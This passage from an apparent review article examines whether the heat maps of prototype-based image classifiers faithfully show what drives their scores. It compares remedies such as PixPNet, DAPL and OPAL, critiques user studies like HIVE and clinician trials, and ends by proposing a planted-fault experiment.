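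Suppose a label in the corner of each mammogram shows which hospital took the image, and one hospital sends in far more malignant cases. An ordinary prototype network might learn a prototype for the label, and a radiologist could notice that its heat map highlights the corner. The penalty rules out that map. But the label still helps to predict the diagnosis, so training rewards the network for passing the label's information to a cell over the mass. The heat map would then highlight the mass, as a radiologist would want, while the score still depended on the label, so the penalty would have hidden a fault that the original map revealed.

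A test could detect whether the score depends on pixels outside the marked region by changing those pixels and measuring the score again. The share of the heat map that falls on the lesion can't reveal this dependence, because the network was trained to increase that share. The body-part scores have the same weakness.

Lin and Wright's results illustrate the difference between overlapping a body part and being accurate. Their Coverage measure is high when most prototypes overlap a labelled body part and most parts have a prototype. PixPNet scored 0.250, the lowest of the networks they compared, although it is the only one with a guarantee about location. ProtoPNet scored 0.443, and DAPL with the penalty scored 0.596.

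A simpler option, which Chen and colleagues proposed for ProtoPNet, is to remove the prototypes that seem to respond to the background. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on CUB, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by about one point, which is within the variation between runs. The remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before.

### What attention changes

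Vision transformers make the location problem harder because they exchange information between patches through self-attention. For each patch, the network computes a set of weights and uses them to average the vectors of all patches. If the head has 90 per cent of the weight in the average for the patch at the bird's tail, the resulting vector mostly describes the head. A head prototype could then match at the tail, and the heat map would highlight the tail.

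After a single layer of ordinary self-attention, every patch in a transformer can depend on the whole image. Transformers usually add each patch's own vector back in after self-attention, so some information tends to stay where it was, but PixPNet's box would still always cover the entire image. Its guarantee would therefore not rule out any part of the image.

DAPL has this problem too, even though its backbone is convolutional. It inserts a self-attention layer with ten sets of weights, called heads, between the backbone and the prototypes. Each class has ten prototypes, one for each head, which is meant to stop them from all learning the same feature. In Lin and Wright's formula, the layer passes only the weighted averages to the prototypes, without adding back the cell's own vector. Nothing ties a cell's content to its position, so the network can easily move background information onto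 the bird. Lin and Wright measure where the maps fall but don't test whether the highlighted pixels produce the scores.

Janusz and colleagues ran such a test on transformers, using Sacha and colleagues' attack. The attack barely lowered the scores of ProtoViT and the transformer version of ProtoQuant, but it moved their boxes by more than 20 per cent. When ProtoQuant used a convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny, its score fell more, by 6.8 per cent, but its boxes moved less, by 11.7 per cent.

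Janusz and colleagues attribute the transformer's steadier scores to its global attention, which lets each score draw on the whole photograph. If they're right, the low activation change is not evidence of locality, because a score that depends a little on every area may be hard to shift by changing any one of them.

ProtoQuant's similarity formula probably contributes as well. At each position, the network multiplies the similarities to all its stored vectors by a large constant and applies a softmax, which pushes the best match close to 1. With two stored vectors, if the best match leads by 10 after the multiplication, it scores 0.99995. If an attack reduced the lead to 8, it would still score 0.9997. The underlying similarity could therefore change considerably without visibly changing the score.

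*OPAL*, also from 2026, uses only convolutional backbones and leaves transformers to future work. Its prototypes are fixed directions, five for each class, instead of copies of training patches. The network learns to produce features that line up with them. At each grid cell, a softmax over all the prototypes prevents the cell from matching several of them strongly. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, OPAL reaches 85.6 per cent on CUB and 90.3 per cent on cars, compared with 84.2 and 87.8 per cent for the plain backbone.

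In its final step, OPAL scales the list of all similarity scores to length 1 and picks the class whose reference direction is nearest. Each reference direction gives equal weight to the class's own five prototypes and none to the others, so the predicted class is the one whose five scores have the largest sum. This is almost the same rule as PixPNet's.

The location claim has no such support. OPAL converts the winning cell's position to the photograph by simple rescaling, and the paper calls the resulting image patch the exact evidence for the score. Only the latent patch is exact evidence, since the backbone may have drawn on a much larger area of the photograph to compute it. The paper supports its image patches mainly with examples and with measures of how consistently the patches cover the same body part. Neither shows that the pixels in a patch produced the score.

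### The remedies side by side

These designs all still compute the class totals from the similarity scores, so they differ mainly in what they establish about which part of the image drives each score.

| Remedy | Location | Accuracy on CUB | Claims left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet with a 9.7% receptive field | Guaranteed: pixels outside the box can't lower the score | 75.3%, compared with 81.8% without a limit | Resemblance, and location within the box |
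| Alignment loss and random masking (ProtoPNet) | No guarantee, but the attack lowers the score by 1.7% instead of 23.7% | 76.5%, compared with 76.4% without the remedy | Resemblance |
| Background penalty (DAPL) | No guarantee | 81.7%, compared with 81.6% without the penalty | Location and resemblance |
| Fixed prototypes (OPAL) | No guarantee | 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the plain backbone | Location and resemblance |
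| Fixed set of learned vectors (ProtoQuant, transformer) | No guarantee; the attack lowers the score by 0.07% but moves the box by 20.3% | 85.2% | Resemblance |

PixPNet with a short backbone is the only safe choice here for someone who needs to know which pixels could have influenced a match. The alignment loss is more attractive where accuracy matters most, but its effect differed between ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, so it has to be measured again for every new network and dataset.

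Scores based on labelled body parts are the only tests of the resemblance claim in the table. If a smaller box contains only a woodpecker's head, the viewer can rule out the wing and the tree as reasons for the match. But none of these networks shows which property of the head produced the match.

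## What user studies can and cannot show

Prototype networks are meant to be read by people, and user studies can test whether their explanations look right to viewers. Such studies measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because viewers see only a photograph, a highlighted area and a prototype, and none of these shows which pixels produced the similarity score.

### What experts' ratings measure

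Medical researchers often ask for ratings of a network's explanations. For *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist scored ProtoPNet's explanations of breast masses from one to five. She found them satisfactory for 89 per cent of the masses that the network classified as malignant, but only 50 per cent of those it classified as benign. She gave lower scores to explanations that highlighted an irrelevant region or missed one where she would have looked. A heat map that accurately showed a network relying on the wrong tissue would therefore have scored badly, while a misleading heat map could have scored well if it highlighted the regions she expected.

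Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, asked two radiologists about a ProtoPNet that classifies lesions in digital breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that images the breast in slices. Of 22 matches between a lesion and a prototype, one radiologist accepted 14 as similar and the other 10. They trusted 13 and 7 of the classifications, respectively. One of them said that the explanations didn't fit the signs radiologists learn, but that the computer probably reads a different range of greys. Ratings can't show whether she was right. The network's balanced accuracy was only 70 per cent, so the low trust may also have been justified.

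The network that people rate higher isn't necessarily the more accurate one. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, showed seven final-year medical students prototypes from two networks that interpret electrocardiograms. The students accepted 82.9 per cent of one network's matches as convincing and 67.9 per cent of the other's. The p-value, 0.0156, is the smallest that the test can give with seven people, so all seven must have favoured the same network. The network they favoured was slightly less accurate, scoring 0.881 against 0.900 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The study used only correct predictions, so it doesn't show whether wrong ones would have convinced the students too.

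In the weakest checks, people judge only whether a prototype suits the predicted class. A picture of a filling suits the answer "filling" even if it played no part in the calculation. In one such check of *CaliDent-Net* (2026), a network for dental X-rays, a clinical co-author who was not blinded approved 38 of 40 prototypes. The paper treats this result with caution.

### Questions with a right answer

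A stronger test asks a question whose answer depends on what the network does. There are three common designs:

- **Predicting the output:** participants see the explanation without the network's answer and try to work out the answer.
- **Spotting errors:** participants see predictions with their explanations and decide which predictions are correct.
- **Finding a planted fault:** researchers train the network to rely on something it shouldn't, like the yellow square on the stop signs, and participants look for it.

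Studies that ask participants to spot the network's errors are the hardest to interpret, because a faithful explanation of a mistake needn't look like a mistake. If a network confuses two woodpeckers because their heads are alike, an accurate display shows two similar heads. Asking participants to predict the network's output tests faithfulness more directly, provided that they can't guess the answer from the photograph. Studies that plant a fault in the network test it most directly, since the researchers know at least part of what the network uses.

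### HIVE

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree alongside Grad-CAM, a saliency method, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions. The comparison of all four used bird photographs from CUB, and participants never saw the species names, so they couldn't rely on knowledge of birds.

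In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The ProtoPNet version left out most technical details and showed the matches between prototypes and image regions. For ProtoTree, participants followed the network's path through the tree and judged the last two branching points themselves, which led them to one of four species.

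| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people believe predictions even when they are wrong. The figures for ProtoTree and Grad-CAM fit this, but ProtoPNet's 53.6 per cent is within the margin of error of 50 per cent. No group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations raised confidence. The gap between how often participants believed correct and wrong predictions was widest for ProtoPNet, at 19.6 percentage points compared with 3.2 for ProtoTree, so its displays gave participants some help in spotting errors.

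ProtoTree's poor results don't seem to come from confusion about decision trees, because participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple example tree.

The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, so the right species and the network's answer were always the same. But when the network in the Grad-CAM test was wrong, participants identified its answer 53.6 per cent of the time and the right species only 26.4 per cent. Kim and colleagues didn't run the distinction task on wrong predictions for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so nobody knows whether the scores for those networks, 54.5 and 33.8 per cent, reflect an ability to identify the network's answer or the right species.

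Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its match. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was almost zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, it was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, where a negative value means agreement (presumably because the best match has rank 1). Neither value was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values are what ten data points would give, probably one for each prototype in a display. So small a sample can't rule out even a fairly strong relationship, so ProtoPNet's result is inconclusive.

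Participants wanted explanations even though they used them poorly. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Three questions about six networks

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for relying on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, and for showing rectangles that can cover much more than the heat map's peak. They asked online workers to choose between pairs instead of giving ratings, and replaced the rectangles with an outline of the area where the heat map was above 70 per cent.

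They trained six prototype networks on CUB, Stanford Cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals from ImageNet. The six were four networks from earlier studies, Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have parts that can shift position, and SPARROW, which adds loss terms to make prototypes narrower and more distinct. They also included ACE for comparison, a method that extracts recurring image segments but doesn't classify.

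The workers answered three questions:

1. Does the outlined part of the prototype contain identifying parts of the subject, and nothing else?
2. Do the outlined parts of the prototype and the new image show the same thing?
3. Which class did the network choose?

For the first two questions, participants compared two examples and could accept either, both or neither. The table gives the percentage of examples they accepted and, for the third question, the percentage of correct answers.

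| Method | Good prototype | Similar match | Network's class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Workers accepted nearly nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes, although its heat maps had done barely better than random pixels in the deletion test. The two studies used different backbones and drawing rules, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that a prototype can look sensible even when its heat map shows little about what drives the score.

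The results in the second column count against the resemblance claim. Even for the best network, workers saw a likeness in fewer than half of the matches, and all the matches came from the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. Misplaced outlines may explain some of the cases where workers saw no likeness.

We can learn little about the images from the high scores in the last column. Workers saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes, each with a class number and a confidence figure. They could ignore the images and choose the class number that appeared most often with high confidence. The task therefore tests whether people can follow the scoring. ProtoPool's result supports this reading, because each of its prototypes came with three class numbers, and accuracy fell to 48.8 per cent.

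Davoodi and colleagues also left out images for which the top ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's decision. On CUB, the top ten were enough for only 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for only 39 per cent.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people only the prototypes of a class, without a new image, and asked them to name the class from a list of ten everyday objects and animals. The participants were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree, whose paths include prototypes from other classes. This shows that people can recognise a snowmobile from pictures of its parts, but not that the network classifies snowmobiles by those parts.

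### Clinicians at work

Other studies measure whether explanations help experts do their job. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review covering many kinds of explanation, found that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and that diagnosis improved in 23 of 34. Increased trust isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful, but better diagnosis might be, though only if the study separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. A comparison of clinicians with and without AI, such as the one in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), can't separate the two effects by itself.

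Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of a model's estimates from the effect of its explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. In the first stage they worked without the model, in the second they saw the estimates of an adapted ProtoPNet, and in the third they also saw its prototypes and heat maps. At least a day passed between stages.

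| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions led to a large improvement. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, and it could also be due to practice, because everyone completed the stages in the same order. Confidence rose significantly, but trust in the model did not.

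The averages also hide opposite reactions. Six clinicians improved when they saw the explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, while four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One who improved wrote that seeing where the model looked had increased their trust and understanding. Another wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

Even a clear improvement in the clinicians' estimates would not have shown that the heat maps were accurate. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so a clinician who copied every estimate would have done better than the group did in any stage. An explanation that persuaded clinicians to defer to the model would therefore have reduced their errors, even if it was inaccurate.

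Testing people on cases where the model fails avoids this problem, because deferring to the model doesn't help them. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with an AI agent that drives a simulated racing car. Two groups of 25 people judged the agent's safety, one with prototype explanations and one without. When the agent failed in unfamiliar conditions, the group with prototypes was better at recognising the danger, while the other group tended to overestimate safety. This is more convincing evidence that explanations can be useful, although the agent is not an image classifier. Neither group saw wrong prototypes, however, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing any examples.

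### Finding a planted fault

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether people without training in machine learning could correct a faulty ProtoPNet. They pasted a coloured square onto every training photograph of 100 CUB species, using a different colour for each species. The network learned 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers identified 27 that clearly depended on the squares.

Fifty-one people completed the task of removing every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured patch. The researchers rejected 20 submissions from participants who had found two or fewer of the 27, or had removed more than two prototypes from photographs without a square. The remaining 31 participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took about half an hour. Only four people earned the bonus for finding all the errors within 30 minutes.

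This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. The instructions described what to look for, so participants didn't have to discover the fault themselves. More importantly, the answer key was based on the display. A prototype counted as faulty if its box, and the boxes of its closest matches in the training set, lay on coloured squares. If a prototype responded to a square while its box lay on the bird, it would have counted as sound, and a participant who left it alone would not have been marked wrong. In the traffic sign experiment, the heat maps failed to highlight a planted square in this way.

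Removing the chosen prototypes lowered the network's accuracy on photographs without squares by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Removal may have failed to improve accuracy because the network still relied on the squares through other prototypes, or because the removed prototypes did little harm when no square was present.

### Why neither success nor failure settles the question

People can succeed with an unfaithful heat map by recognising the object themselves. In HIVE's distinction task, a participant could compare the bird in the photograph with the birds in the four sets of prototypes and choose the closest. If participants found the right answer this way for 39 per cent of the photographs and guessed on the rest, they would score about 54 per cent (39 + 61/4), almost exactly ProtoPNet's result, wherever the boxes were placed.

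People can also do poorly with a faithful heat map because the network's features mean nothing to them. The sonographer who complained about the boxes added that "maybe the algorithm can" analyse areas that the naked eye can't. If so, the boxes could have been accurate but useless to the sonographer. Low scores in HIVE or low similarity ratings from radiologists therefore don't prove that a heat map is in the wrong place.

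A comparison with random explanations solves part of the problem. *ProDG* (2026) asked participants to choose between an explanation built from the classes that the network activated most strongly and one built from random classes. On ImageNet, participants chose the explanation from the most activated classes significantly more often than chance. But they could reject an explanation made of kitchen appliances for a photograph of a dog without knowing anything about the network.

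*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) comes closer by varying how correct the explanations were and counting how many of 20 AI decisions each participant predicted correctly. Participants could not rely on domain knowledge or visual intuition, so they had to learn the AI's rule to do better than chance.

### A proposed experiment

A similar experiment could test the heat maps of prototype networks. The following design is a proposal that none of the studies above has carried out:

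1. Train a PixPNet with a short backbone on bird photographs, and paste a coloured square onto every training photograph of certain species. Pixels outside PixPNet's box can't lower the similarity score, so the researchers don't have to trust an upsampled map. Train a second network without squares to measure false alarms.
2. Erase the squares from test photographs and keep the matches whose scores collapse. These are the matches that depend on the fault.
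3. Prepare three displays for each prediction, with the same photographs and scores. One shows the true boxes, one moves them to the bird's head, and one puts them in random places.
4. Assign each participant to one kind of display, without mentioning the squares.
5. Show new photographs in which the bird belongs to one species and the square to another, and ask what the network will answer. Then ask what the network relies on and how convincing the explanations were.

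The conflicting photographs are essential. A participant who goes by the bird will give the wrong answer, so recognising the species no longer helps.

| Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| True boxes lead to the best predictions | Participants learned something from the location |
| All three groups predict equally well | Participants found the fault without the boxes |
| All three groups do no better than chance | Even accurate boxes didn't reveal the fault |
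| Boxes on the head convince most but lead to the worst predictions | Plausible explanations misled participants |

Such a study would need more people than most of those above. If 50 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another found the fault, researchers would need about 93 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 50 per group, the number in each HIVE study, the chance would be only slightly above 50 per cent.

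People can easily understand a coloured square once a box surrounds it, so their success would show only that they can use an accurate location. The researchers could repeat the experiment with JPEG compression as the planted fault. An accurate box would then surround an ordinary-looking head, and participants would probably miss the fault with all three displays.
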